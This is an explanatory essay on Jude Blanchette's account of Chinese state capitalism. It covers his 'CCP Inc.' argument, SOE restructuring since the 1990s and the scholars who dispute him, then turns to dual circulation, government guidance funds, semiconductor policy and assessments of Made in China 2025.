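# Jude Blanchette on Chinese State Capitalism and Techno-Industrial Policy

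## China's state-led economy before 2020 and Blanchette's work on it

Jude Blanchette is an American analyst of Chinese politics who writes about how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) runs the country and its economy. He lived and worked in China for more than a decade, most recently in Beijing at the Conference Board, a business research organization, where he studied the Party's workings and their effect on foreign companies and investors. His book *China's New Red Guards* (2019) follows the neo-Maoists, a far-left movement that opposes much of the market reform since Mao Zedong's death. According to the South China Morning Post's *The underrated influence of modern neo-Maoists on China's Communist Party*, they were drawn to Xi Jinping early because he believed in a strong, centralized Party and tighter state control of the economy. From 2019 to 2024 Blanchette worked at a Washington policy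 institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he held the Freeman Chair in China Studies and wrote his main texts on the Chinese economy. RAND, another American policy research organization, then made him the first director of its China Research Center, as it announced in *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024). RAND's list of *International Chairs* still showed him in that post in August 2026.

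Western writers mostly call the system Blanchette studies state capitalism, in which markets operate but the state owns, finances or directs much of business for its own ends. Lenin used the term in the 1920s for the New Economic Policy, under which Soviet state enterprises traded alongside private firms. Andrew Batson, research director at the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics, thinks it fits China about as well as any single phrase could. His chapter in Kennedy and Blanchette's *Chinese State Capitalism* (2021) says that state-owned enterprises (SOEs), which the central or a local government owns or controls, produce 25 to 30 percent of China's GDP. Adding the government's own output brings the public share to around 40 percent. In France, Italy and West Germany, the SOE share never passed 10 to 13 percent, even at its peak in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the United States it has been 1 or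 2 percent since the 1990s.

Batson finds that the SOE share of Chinese GDP barely moved in 25 years, while China's share of world output grew from about 3.5 percent in 2000 to about 17 percent in 2018. By then Chinese SOEs produced about 4.5 percent of world GDP, more than the entire economy of France, India or Brazil. They were also less profitable than their private rivals. Over two decades, the median return on assets was 5.6 percent at the listed subsidiaries of SOEs and 8.4 percent at other listed companies. Batson attributes the weaker firms' ability to keep pace to finance. Direct budget subsidies to SOEs come to only about 0.2 percent of GDP, but state institutions control 85 to 90 percent of the country's financial assets, and SOEs can borrow and sell shares on easier terms than anyone else.

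### Building the state sector, 1993 to 2003

In *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."*, Blanchette (2020) rejects the familiar account that China moved steadily from a command economy to a market one after 1978. Party leaders and intellectuals fought throughout the 1980s over how large the market should be and whether it was legitimate at all, until Deng Xiaoping, then the paramount leader, declared in 1992 that there would be "no more debate." That same year, a Party congress wrote the "socialist market economy" into official doctrine. Blanchette sees this change, which many foreigners took as a surrender to capitalism, as the beginning of a deliberate blend in which the Party kept political control and the state kept the largest industries, while commercial firms got more room.

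The Company Law of 1993 laid the legal groundwork by introducing limited liability and transferable shares. A state factory could now become a corporation and sell some of its shares to the public while the party-state (the CCP and the government it controls) remained the ultimate owner. Hundreds of business groups formed this way. About a hundred of them received subsidies and protection, and later became known as the "national team."

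Beijing had looked to the Japanese *keiretsu* and South Korean *chaebol*, large groups of linked companies, as models for organizing large-scale production. It could not copy either one whole, and neither had a ruling party embedded in its firms. A chaebol rests on a family network, and the CCP had systematically broken such networks after 1949. A keiretsu has its own bank at the center, but Beijing did not want to give up control of credit to semi-independent groups, so it kept lending in the big state commercial banks.

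In 1999, after several years of experiments, the Party's Central Committee adopted a restructuring plan under the slogan "grasp the big, release the small," with Premier Zhu Rongji in charge. The state merged large SOEs into conglomerates under central or local government control and sold thousands of smaller ones, often to their own managers and frequently at bargain prices. Tens of millions of workers lost the lifetime security known as the "iron rice bowl." The state kept a few hundred large firms in steel, energy, banking, telecommunications and similar industries.

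Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls in his chapter for Kennedy and Blanchette that everyone knew the leadership meant to keep SOEs at the core of the economy, because it said so repeatedly. Experts nonetheless treated the statements as a rear-guard action, a way to cut costs and prepare the big firms for a market economy that was coming anyway. The facts of 1999 fit that reading about as well as they fit Blanchette's, because the government would have sold the small firms first whether it wanted to privatize slowly or to keep a smaller, richer state sector permanently.

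China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in late 2001, after 15 years of negotiation by the count in Tan's *How the WTO Changed China* (2021). Foreign governments hoped that membership would bind the country to reform. One of China's commitments was that the government "would not influence, directly or indirectly, commercial decisions" at state-owned or state-invested enterprises. Batson points out that this pledge is hard to reconcile with the more direct control over SOEs that came later.

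The last piece was the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), created in 2003 to oversee the central government's SOEs, which then numbered 189. Its model was Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, which earned high returns on public assets while keeping to a strategic direction that the government favored. Singapore also appealed to Chinese leaders politically, because a single party had stayed dominant there while the country grew rich. Unlike Temasek, which is an investor, SASAC spent its first decade supervising firms one by one, checking their output and performance. In 2014 an analyst at the Peterson Institute for International Economics was still writing about "the long wait for a Chinese Temasek."

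### "China Inc." and its doubters

Zhu's restructuring coincided with a push to invest abroad. China had accumulated foreign exchange, and the government, worried about inflation at home, decided to spend it on overseas assets. Any Chinese firm with a decent project could in theory take part, but Blanchette writes that SOEs accounted for more than 80 percent of the outward investment.

Foreigners began to use the label "China Inc." for China's state-owned champions, state banks and government acting together abroad. The label caught on after China joined the WTO, and especially in 2005, when the state oil company CNOOC tried and failed to buy the American oil company Unocal. The journalist Ted Fishman used it as the title of a book at about the same time.

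In September 2005, "The Myth of China Inc" in *The Economist* was already disputing the idea that Chinese firms were the commercial arm of an expansionist state. The article described rival bureaucracies fighting one another across Chinese industry and concluded that this idea missed "a more complicated and disorderly reality." SOEs had their own commercial aims, ministries had competing ones, and smaller private companies just wanted profit. Later research on the oil companies, which had caused the alarm, supported the skeptics. Batson cites it as evidence that the companies' own ambitions drove many of their early foreign purchases more than government instructions did.

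This is strong evidence against the version of China Inc. in which Beijing gives orders and firms carry them out. It is much weaker evidence against foreign competitors' actual complaint, which was about the firms' financial advantages. A company can ignore the planning ministry and still borrow from a state bank at a rate no private rival could get. The disorder that *The Economist* described and the financial advantage that Batson measures were probably both real.

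Hirson's *State Capitalism and the Evolution of "China, Inc."* (2019) described a heated debate inside China over private firms' disadvantages against less efficient but politically powerful SOEs. The same system was then central to American trade and technology disputes with Beijing. A year later, Blanchette argued that earlier skeptics had correctly described the system's faults but failed to notice that Beijing was repairing them. This led him to claim that a new system, "CCP Inc.," had replaced the old one.

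### Why planning came back

This doesn't explain why a government that had benefited so much from markets turned back toward planning. China had no domestic collapse, war or sudden change of leadership that would account for the shift, and Naughton says nobody foresaw it. His account, the fullest in the 2021 volume, starts with how little planners had been able to do before.

Between 1978 and 2010, China's economy grew by just over 10 percent a year on average. For most of that time, growth came from labor-intensive manufacturing and services, and the state could best support it by opening up foreign trade, letting workers move and building the institutions that markets need. Industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, loans, procurement or protection, had little to add. Planners still wrote plans, and they repeatedly called for mergers in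 the car and steel industries that never happened. They lacked information and policy instruments. In the mid-to-late 1990s they also lacked money, because the government was in a fiscal crisis and Zhu did not want to pay for grand projects. Some of the planners, including Liu He, later admitted that the planning of that decade had failed.

Budget revenue recovered from 10.2 percent of GDP in 1995 to 16.9 percent in 2005, and since GDP was also growing fast, the government had roughly four times as much to spend in real terms. It also had a reason to spend, because the labor force, which had grown very quickly in the 1980s, was due to stop growing in the 2010s, and China was already losing its edge in cheap manufacturing. Officials began looking for "new growth drivers."

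One result was the Medium and Long-term Plan for Science and Technology, drafted in 2005 to cover 2006 to 2020. Most of it was mild and designed to improve conditions for innovation across the economy. Three features look more significant now than they did then: the goal of "indigenous innovation," a set of 16 government-directed megaprojects, and the practice of giving named agencies specific objectives. Most outside reviewers at the time liked the plan, though a few were uneasy about "indigenous innovation."

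Naughton mentions one interpretation of the plan as a political compromise. The top leadership did not want to continue Zhu's style of reform. A "new left" was rising, angry at first about managers buying state firms cheaply and hostile to the market reforms generally. (Blanchette's book covers a closely related subject.) Both camps could accept more spending on people and technology and modest industrial policy, though they agreed on little else.

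Attitudes to state ownership shifted in the same few years. In December 2006 the head of SASAC, Li Rongrong, named seven sectors in which the state must keep absolute control: the military, electricity, oil, telecommunications, coal, civil aviation and shipping. The list implied that the state might give up control of all other sectors, but this did not happen, and the emphasis moved toward building large SOEs with an international presence.

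China's moderate shift toward state intervention became more confident after the 2008 financial crisis. China responded to the crisis with an enormous stimulus, which worked, while the American model lost much of its prestige with the Chinese public. Leaders concluded that decisive intervention should work elsewhere too, which Naughton considers entirely logical. In 2010, Premier Wen Jiabao told the legislature that the socialist system was superior in its "concentration of resources to achieve big things." This is Naughton's own translation, which he notes is much sharper than the official English version.

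Xi became General Secretary of the Party in November 2012. In 2015 his government issued Made in China 2025, a plan to build up advanced industries such as new energy vehicles, high-end manufacturing and new materials. American officials came to see it as the model of Chinese industrial policy. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *An Assessment of the CCP's Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021), Commissioner Michael Wessel lists its tools as subsidies, tax breaks, discriminatory procurement and predatory pricing. Naughton adds that resources for interventionist policy grew especially fast between 2015 and 2018, as leaders became convinced that a technological revolution in communications, data and artificial intelligence gave China a chance it would not get again.

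Naughton is reconstructing a cause after seeing its effect, and he acknowledges that nobody knows where the light-touch version of industrial policy would have led, because the crisis overtook it after only a couple of years. The turn he describes began between 2005 and 2007, under Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao. Blanchette (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives a shorter account in which planning was strong under Mao, gave way after him to what Blanchette calls "authoritarian neo-liberalism," and returned under Xi, who believes that troubles at home and threats abroad call for a more active state. Both accounts can be right if Xi sped up a turn that was already under way, in which case some of what looks like Xi's system began under Hu.

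### The main texts

Blanchette set out his argument in four publications with easily confused titles within a year. The essay that introduced the phrase "CCP Inc." appeared in *China Leadership Monitor*, an online journal, on December 1, 2020. It is the longest of the four statements in his own voice and the one with the historical detail.

*Confronting the Challenge of Chinese State Capitalism* followed on January 22, 2021, two days after Joe Biden took office. It is a short commentary addressed to the new administration, part of a CSIS series of forecasts, and it contains most of Blanchette's advice for Washington. People often confuse it with *Chinese State Capitalism: Diagnosis and Prognosis*, a volume that Blanchette edited with his CSIS colleague Scott Kennedy. CSIS also held a public event with a similar name in February 2021, *Confronting Chinese State Capitalism*, which Blanchette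 and Kennedy moderated.

The first page of Blanchette's congressional testimony is misdated April 15, 2020. The hearing took place on April 15, 2021, according to the transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, and the testimony cites work published in March 2021. He therefore testified after writing the "CCP Inc." essay, and was building on it.

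The edited volume came out in October 2021 and grew out of a two-day workshop held the previous March. It received funding from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers. Blanchette wrote only the two-page introduction, which repeats his view that the past decade had produced a new paradigm of Chinese state capitalism and warns that some of the contributors disagree.

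## The "CCP Inc." argument of 2020 and its critics

The older label "China Inc." evoked state-owned champions that depended on explicit subsidies and kept mostly to upstream industries such as steel and energy. Blanchette argued in December 2020 that this no longer described what foreign competitors faced. Beijing could now draw on state-owned, private and mixed-ownership firms in everything "from rare earths to fintech," and these firms raised money on global stock and bond markets as well as from state banks. He called this system "CCP Inc." and argued that it emerged after Xi took power in late 2012 and accelerated markedly in 2015 and 2016. His case rests on changes in how the state steers companies, the Party's position inside them, the size of the largest state-owned enterprises and the closeness of ties among Chinese firms.

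### The state as investor

SASAC had supervised SOEs one by one, and by the 2010s it had too many to watch. Blanchette cites research by the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who found that China's 100 largest conglomerates contained an average of 500 companies each in 1995 and more than 15,000 in 2015. Many of those companies also operated abroad, where SASAC's methods were even less suitable.

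The Party's Central Committee adopted an alternative at its Third Plenum in November 2013. The state would move from "managing enterprises to managing capital" through state-owned capital investment companies. A pilot program the next year covered ten central companies and more than a hundred local ones. Xu Hongcai, then deputy finance minister, explained in 2015 that SASAC gives its directive to the investment company rather than to the operating firm. The investment company owns shares in that firm, so it can use its shareholder rights or its influence on the board to pass the directive along as an owner's decision.

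Blanchette takes the term "investor state" for this arrangement from the political scientists Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire. An investor state steers firms by holding and moving capital, and because it can buy into any company, its influence extends well beyond SOEs. Government guidance funds, which pool state and private money for favored industries, apply the same method to industrial policy. Blanchette compares the planners to venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail but make enough of them that some will succeed.

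The USCC (2021), the congressional commission that heard Blanchette's testimony, found that Chinese corporate law also gives the state substantial governance rights as an investor, obliges all firms to serve the state's development goals, and gives other minority shareholders minimal protection. The new investment companies handled modest sums, however. One of them, Guoxin, put 187.2 billion yuan ($26.9 billion) into projects abroad over ten years. In *CCP Inc. Reshaping*, the final report of the research project that grew out of Blanchette's essay, Naughton and Boland (2023) think such companies are probably "a drop in the bucket" beside the big state financial institutions.

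### The Party inside the firm

As the government stepped back from managing SOEs directly, the Party became more involved in them. At a meeting in October 2016, Xi said that Party organizations in SOEs should exhibit their "leading core role." In January 2017, SASAC told central SOEs to write Party building into their articles of association. That October, the Nineteenth Party Congress amended the Party's constitution to say that Party committees in SOEs "discuss and decide on major issues of their enterprise." Blanchette considers this amendment perhaps the most important step.

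Naughton and Boland describe a change in how SOEs make large decisions. In the past, the chief executive made the strategic choice, and the Party committee reviewed it before it went to the board but had little power. Under rules that Beijing released at the start of 2020, the committee makes the initial decision, the chief executive turns it into a proposal and the board approves it. The Party secretary routinely chairs the board, so the Party controls both the initial decision and the final approval. Major foreign investments also go through this procedure.

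Private firms have Party committees as well, though their role is less clear. The political scientist William Norris, in his chapter for Kennedy and Blanchette, reports that the Central Committee has instructed enterprises with more than seven Party members to form a committee of three to five people. He thinks this gives the Party, with fairly little effort, an "option" on control that it can use later if needed. Blanchette admits that firms apply the rules unevenly. He also thinks Beijing is willing to allow companies more commercial freedom when the Party is present in them, because it trusts them more.

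### Mergers, cross-shareholdings and the port of Piraeus

The number of central SOEs fell from 189 in 2003 to 96 by the time Blanchette wrote, and SASAC expected perhaps 80 within a decade. In 2015 it merged the country's two big train makers into CRRC, the world's largest, and in 2019 two shipbuilders merged to form another world leader. Blanchette acknowledges that consolidation began before Xi, but he thinks it now aims more at size for its own sake than at competitiveness. Naughton and Boland see the same change but date it to four years before Xi took office, in about 2008, when planners stopped insisting on at least two competitors in every sector.

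Blanchette considers the ties among firms the most underrated part of the system. His main example is COSCO Shipping, a state-owned group with about $100 billion in assets, more than 1,200 ships and 2018 revenue of more than $42 billion. COSCO and other SOEs, such as the port and shipping group China Merchants, owned shares in each other, and COSCO had nearly 100 strategic alliances with fellow SOEs. Its president had been president of China Merchants, whose chairman had been vice chairman of COSCO. In 2017, at SASAC's direction, COSCO raised more than $1 billion from nine central SOEs to buy 20 ships.

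Blanchette calls CCP Inc. an ecosystem and not a chain of command because these ties link companies to each other, and much of the help they give one another needs no order from above. Firms also have their own aims, some of which conflict with Beijing's. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to say exactly where the Party's influence ends and a company's autonomy begins.

He uses the Greek port of Piraeus as his example of how the ecosystem operates abroad. In 2008, COSCO signed a deal to run much of the port, according to CEPA's *Chinese Influence in Greece*. It took 51 percent of the port authority after a 2016 tender and raised its stake to 67 percent in October 2021. The Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, puts COSCO's investment there at more than $600 million. In 2019, a COSCO subsidiary also bought a rail company licensed to run trains into Europe. Other Chinese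 companies followed. Huawei won the contract to replace the port authority's computer network in 2018, and two Chinese state banks obtained licenses to operate in Greece. State Grid, China's main electricity network company, invested $352 million in the Greek grid operator, ADMIE.

Piraeus certainly shows Chinese firms clustering, but it is weaker evidence that anyone in Beijing arranged the cluster. Banks of every nationality follow their clients abroad, and *CCP Inc. In Greece* (Boland et al., 2022) recounts that Greece was selling assets because its creditors demanded it. COSCO's 2017 share sale is better evidence of state steering, because Blanchette can name the agency that directed it.

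### The $63 trillion figure

In the CSIS commentary of January 2021, Blanchette wrote that China's 96 largest SOEs held more than $63 trillion in combined assets, equivalent to nearly 80 percent of global GDP. This figure cannot be right. State Grid, which the commentary lists among the world's five largest companies, had assets of $613.8 billion in 2020, according to Boland and colleagues. Even 96 companies of that size would hold only about $59 trillion, and COSCO, another large firm, had only a sixth as much as State Grid.

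The likeliest explanation is that the total is in yuan and someone gave it a dollar sign. At the exchange rate implied by the State Grid figures, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 63 trillion yuan comes to roughly $9.4 trillion, or 12 percent of world GDP. The average SOE on the list would then have about $98 billion in assets, close to COSCO's size, which is much more plausible. (Comparing assets with GDP is awkward in any case, since GDP measures a single year's output.)

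The corrected figure of $9.4 trillion is less than a sixth of the original, though still an enormous sum for companies that answer to one ruling party. The correction matters most to the commentary, which uses the original number to show the new Biden administration how daunting the problem is. The December essay does not include that number, and Blanchette's account of state investors, Party committees and cross-shareholdings does not depend on it.

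### How much of this began with Xi

The political scientists Wendy Leutert and Sarah Eaton, in their chapter for Kennedy and Blanchette, list "CCP Inc." among the claims they dispute. They find Xi's vision for SOEs "surprisingly consistent" with Hu Jintao's. Both leaders wanted large state firms that could compete worldwide and still obey, and both pursued this by redesigning agencies, controlling executives' careers, and using Party committees and campaigns. Xi relied more on the Party's instruments, which Leutert and Eaton call a deepening of old practice. The Party moved 14 top executives from one leading central SOE to another in ten years under Hu and 19 in five years under Xi, raising the yearly rate from 1.4 to 3.8.

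They also maintain that under Hu, Party committees already had decisive authority over the most important SOE matters before the board took its final vote. Naughton and Boland call the committees of that period relatively powerless. Leutert and Eaton add that practice varied from firm to firm, and both accounts would fit a rule that many companies applied loosely before 2012 and few could ignore by 2020.

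Batson's numbers give some support to the case for continuity. Besides the steady SOE share of GDP, he reports that Party organizations existed in 17 percent of private companies in 2000, 35 percent in 2010 and 48 percent in 2018, so they spread slightly faster per year before 2010 than after. The flat SOE share does little to contradict Blanchette, who never claimed that the state was taking over more of the economy. The figures on Party organizations are a bigger problem for his argument, since they suggest that the Party's advance into private business was well under way before Xi. However, they only count organizations and don't measure how much power each one has.

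Hsieh's chapter in the same volume gives the best evidence that the line between state and private has blurred. By 2019, about 100,000 private owners had joint ventures with state owners. These private owners held about 35 percent of China's registered capital, up from 16 percent in 2000, while the share held by the state owners at the top of the network fell from about 33 percent to 21 percent.

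His examples complicate the idea that such ties mainly transmit Beijing's wishes to firms. In both, a company used a state shareholder to get past an obstacle the state had created. In the late 1990s the carmaker Chery could not get a production permit because central planners did not want small companies taking sales from the large state-led carmakers. Chery sold 20 percent of itself to Shanghai Automobile, legally became its subsidiary and went ahead with production. It grew into China's largest car exporter. The private East Hope Group entered the aluminum business, which the state-owned company Chinalco dominated, after forming a joint venture with a local government.

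### Rival names and the technology crackdown

Arthur Kroeber, a longtime analyst of the Chinese economy, doubts that even "state capitalism" is the right term. In his chapter for Kennedy and Blanchette, he argues that the term implies a single state directing most companies toward strategic ends. Most Chinese product markets are fiercely competitive. The state's holdings belong to central agencies, local governments and groups of SOEs, whose aims often conflict. Foreign-invested firms made 36 percent of China's exports in 2020, against 8 percent for SOEs. The state does restrict the market for corporate control. In about a quarter of the economy, a company can change owners only if officials decide that it should.

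Kroeber suggests "venture capitalist state" instead, which is very close to Blanchette's own comparison. They disagree mostly about results. Kroeber sees no reason to assume that more money will make industrial policy succeed more often. Blanchette also expects waste and overcapacity, and in his 2020 essay he conceded that Beijing had yet to create good incentives. But he believed that critics who dwelt on the system's contradictions were using an outdated opposition between state and market.

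A closer rival is "party-state capitalism," the term that Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai proposed in a working paper in November 2020. Blanchette cited the paper a month later, and *Party-state capitalism under Xi*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, presents both labels as names for much the same shift. But Pearson and her colleagues emphasize the Party's political survival, while Blanchette is more concerned with national power and foreign competition. This difference affects how one would expect Beijing to treat a successful private company that has grown too independent. A leadership interested mainly in national power would have strong reasons to protect the company, while one worried about its own survival might curb it.

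In November 2020 Beijing halted the stock market listing of Ant Financial, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and in 2021 it imposed antimonopoly fines and new data rules on much of the technology industry. In his introduction to the October 2021 volume, Blanchette concluded that the Party would have had no need to act if Chinese companies were mere appendages of it. He also concluded that the Party showed how much power it has over these companies when it forced entire sectors to comply with a few announcements.

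Both points are fair, but if obedient firms are evidence of Party control and disobedient ones are evidence of an ecosystem, almost nothing could count against the CCP Inc. theory. Testing the theory requires cases that show who helped whom and what happened when interests diverged.

### What the case studies found

CSIS's *CCP Inc.* project published studies of Guinea, Greece, Portugal and Malaysia in 2022 and one of Argentina in January 2023. Blanchette co-wrote the first two. The researchers mostly chose countries that the press had covered in detail, and none of the cases is typical. Naughton and Boland acknowledge that outsiders cannot observe the system's internal workings and that they infer coordination from a "preponderance of evidence."

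*CCP Inc. In West Africa* by Boland and colleagues (2022) examines SMB-Winning, a consortium that mines bauxite, the ore for aluminum, in Guinea. One member, Hongqiao, is about 70 percent family-owned, and a state conglomerate holds a smaller stake. Three Chinese SOEs built and supplied the consortium's railway, which opened in 2021 and was also meant to serve Chinalco, Hongqiao's domestic competitor. A state bank's $20 billion loan agreement with Guinea in 2017 included mining concessions for three SOEs. SMB-Winning was not among them, but it signed three expansion contracts the following year.

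At Simandou, a huge iron ore deposit in the same country, cooperation was harder. SMB-Winning won half of the site in 2019 by promising a railway and port that an Australian bidder would not commit to. The infrastructure would cost $15 billion, and the ore would cost about twice as much to produce as Australia's. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that SASAC was pushing the project, while a source told the Chinese magazine Caixin that state lenders were not interested because China already had too much steelmaking capacity. Different arms of the state apparently disagreed about a mine that served a declared national interest.

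In Greece, State Grid paid €320 million for 24 percent of ADMIE. Greek media reported that in an earlier tender for a larger stake, it was willing to pay well over €600 million when its main European rival could offer about €300 million. Chinese state banks later lent to ADMIE. Boland and colleagues conclude that State Grid went abroad mainly for profit, even though the bidding and the loans seem to fit the CCP Inc. argument. Analysts estimated its returns abroad at three to five times those at home, and the company had spent 20 years obstructing Beijing's electricity reforms. Its ties to the Chinese state then became a liability, and by 2022 it had failed to enlarge its stake or join the planned cables across the Mediterranean. The trade site Seetao reports that it has since taken a stake in the company behind the Crete power link.

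Private companies took the lead in Malaysia and Portugal, unlike in Argentina, where the project was a deep-space ground station closely tied to state goals. According to Naughton and Boland, Huawei helped its Chinese competitor ZTE win a share of government contracts in Malaysia. In Portugal the conglomerate Fosun took control of a bank that became the first in Europe to issue UnionPay cards, China's counterpart to Visa. Fosun had good reason to help, because in 2017 Chinese regulators moved against it and two other acquisitive groups, Anbang and Hainan Airlines. The heads of those two went to prison, but Fosun's head showed contrition, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, praised the firm for bringing UnionPay into Europe.

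Naughton and Boland conclude that the Party can in some respects discipline Fosun more easily than State Grid. A private owner can lose everything, but the country needs its grid company regardless of who runs it. They find the poorest follow-through in subsidized infrastructure, where the state's control should be most direct. The agencies that promise projects are usually not the ones that build them, and firms stall when they expect to lose money. Visible coordination also provoked a backlash in several countries, although relations often recovered. After the 2018 election, Malaysia's new government negotiated lower prices for Chinese projects and promptly resumed business with Alibaba.

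In their final report, Naughton and Boland are more worried about the crackdown than Blanchette had been in his introduction. They argue that private firms cooperated before 2021 because the Party accepted their success as legitimate, steered them mostly with financial incentives and gave them a goal they could understand. Xi broke with all three practices within about a year. Naughton and Boland therefore expected the system to work less well over the next few years, just as Beijing was asking more of it in its drive for technological self-reliance.

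## Self-reliance, semiconductors and AI from 2020 to 2026

Beijing wants to make critical technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off supply. This goal of self-reliance predates Xi's rule, but in May 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, gave it a new economic framework called dual circulation. The strategy puts the home market first while keeping useful ties to the world economy. Blanchette and Andrew Polk, co-founder of the advisory firm Trivium China, analyzed it that August in the CSIS essay *Dual Circulation and China's New Hedged Integration Strategy*.

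The two "circulations" are China's foreign and domestic trade. Under the new strategy, Chinese producers would sell more at home, and the country would rely less on foreign energy, technology and food. Blanchette and Polk call this approach "hedged integration" and give semiconductors as the extreme example. China would keep using foreign capital and technology where it benefited, but would also build up its own capabilities in case a hostile government or a global downturn interrupted supply.

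Blanchette and Polk interpret the strategy as decoupling on China's own terms. In their view, Chinese leaders already believed that global supply chains were separating and would continue to do so. A country that believes this has good reason to move early, so that it can choose which ties to keep before its rival does. They thought Beijing no longer expected to avoid "the divorce" and wanted to shape its terms.

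Blanchette and Polk had little detail to work with. Some Chinese advisers wanted to stress the international half of the strategy to keep reform going, while others in the security establishment wanted to cut any tie that the United States could exploit. Blanchette and Polk took the slogan seriously because many observers had dismissed "supply-side structural reform" as an empty phrase in 2015, yet it led to real cuts in industrial capacity and a long campaign against financial risk. They also quoted Yu Yongding, a former central bank adviser who wanted more import substitution. They warned that China might copy Germany's high-end manufacturing on a scale that would disrupt other industrial economies.

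That warning was accurate, but the expected shift toward domestic customers didn't happen. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, published in May 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts China's surplus in manufactured goods at around $2 trillion, roughly double the 2019 level. The latest gains are concentrated in chemicals, machinery and industrial equipment, which advanced economies used to dominate. China supplied more than half of world exports of 315 products in 2024, up from 192 in 2021. "Decoupling" describes this poorly, because China became less dependent on imports while other countries became more dependent on China.

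### The diagnosis of April 2021

In his testimony to the congressional commission, Blanchette said Beijing was in a hurry because Xi saw technology as a way both to compete with the United States and to address problems at home, including low productivity, an aging population and environmental damage. Both ideas appear in a speech Xi gave in 2014, well before relations with Washington soured. Xi said that whoever moved first in innovation would gain the advantage, and that better science would largely determine whether China escaped the "middle-income trap," in which a country stops catching up before it becomes rich. Blanchette thought Xi was therefore looking for "a technological fix in lieu of an institutional one."

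Tens if not hundreds of millions of Chinese workers will soon retire, and only a large technological leap could make up for the lost labor. But too much automation would threaten hundreds of millions of factory and logistics jobs in a country where much of the workforce has little education.

Blanchette argued that Xi had combined planning with markets rather than choosing planning over them. In his account, Xi uses markets because they direct capital efficiently, provided that the Party can control them. He keeps them inside the plan because Beijing cannot count on them to make a particular Chinese company dominant or to close a gap in national security. Blanchette compared Beijing's pursuit of an early lead in new technologies with Amazon's strategy of accepting thin profits to expand.

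He concluded that China was in "a decade-long sprint, not a hundred-year marathon." His evidence was the growing number of official targets for 2035, then 14 years away, which were getting much more attention than Xi's goals for 2049. He expected the sprint to produce some important technologies along with enormous waste, overcapacity and broken promises. He borrowed the image of an occasional Sputnik that "illuminates galaxies of mediocrity" from the economists Loren Brandt and Thomas Rawski.

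Blanchette did not think the waste should comfort anyone. An executive at a European company in China had told him that none of the company's local competitors would still be in business in five years, but that it had to compete against them until then.

In his testimony, Blanchette predicted some breakthroughs and a lot of waste, a forecast that is hard to get wrong. It would have been more useful if he had also indicated which industries would succeed and whether the waste would eventually stop the program. There is now enough of a record to say something about both.

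### How a guidance fund works

Blanchette's main example of planning through markets was the government guidance fund. He said there were about 1,800 of these funds and called their management and investment record "spotty, at best." In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Leia Wang uses interviews with private investors, financial advisers and startup employees in China to explain how the money moves.

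A ministry or local government sets up a fund, names the industries it wants to build and puts in state capital. National fund managers rarely choose companies themselves. They invest in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capital firms, that buy shares in companies. Other investors add money along the way. Beijing launched a national venture fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) in 2025 and hopes it will attract a trillion yuan in regional and private capital.

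Each level also adds its own conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible results before their next review, so they often require a company to bring some business back to their area. Private investors use redemption clauses, which appear in more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals. These clauses require the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a stock market listing date. About two-thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable too. Even when a fund has a horizon of 15 to 20 years on paper, the company can therefore face demands for returns in three to five years.

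The national chip fund, usually called the "Big Fund," is the most important example in semiconductors. It began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion), most of it from the Finance Ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. It backed firms along the whole supply chain, including the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment supplier NAURA. Beijing added 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) in 2019. In 2024 it added another 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) to get more AI chips and more of the equipment to make them.

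Wang reports 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) across 2,178 guidance funds at the end of 2024, but this total includes infrastructure partnerships and counts money that investors had promised but not necessarily paid. Without the partnerships, the funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan against a target of 10.39 trillion.

Blanchette cited the failed chipmaker Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) as evidence of weak oversight. He contrasted Beijing's enormous systems of control in Xinjiang and during the Covid-19 outbreak with its failure to stop HSMC from committing "a massive fraud" in an industry that Xi considered vital. His source was the writer Kevin Xu, who had called the company China's "Semiconductor Theranos," after the American blood-testing firm. The comparison also suggests that HSMC is limited evidence of weak oversight, because Theranos deceived investors in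 the United States, where financial regulation is much stricter.

Better evidence for Blanchette's point comes from DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026). *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* finds that corruption, short-term thinking and geographic restrictions have exposed serious weaknesses in local guidance funds generally. It doubts that tighter supervision will be enough, since short fund horizons and politicized decisions are part of the design. Blanchette directs the RAND center where the three work, but he did not co-write the report.

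### Where the money worked

The fullest assessment of Made in China 2025 is *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. State investment through guidance funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, and newer Chinese firms took market share from established foreign ones in every sector the plan targeted. China became globally competitive in electric vehicles, clean energy, ships, drones, high-speed rail and communications equipment. In most of the plan's sectors, however, Chinese companies trailed foreign rivals in global revenue, market share and the most advanced technology. China still depended heavily on foreign firms for some drugs, high-end machine tools, commercial aircraft and cutting-edge chips.

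China also reduced its imports by pressing foreign companies to move production there as a condition of staying in the market. Their factories replace imports and train Chinese suppliers, but they complicate the idea of self-reliance because the technology still belongs to foreign owners. In several fields, these owners kept their best technology outside China.

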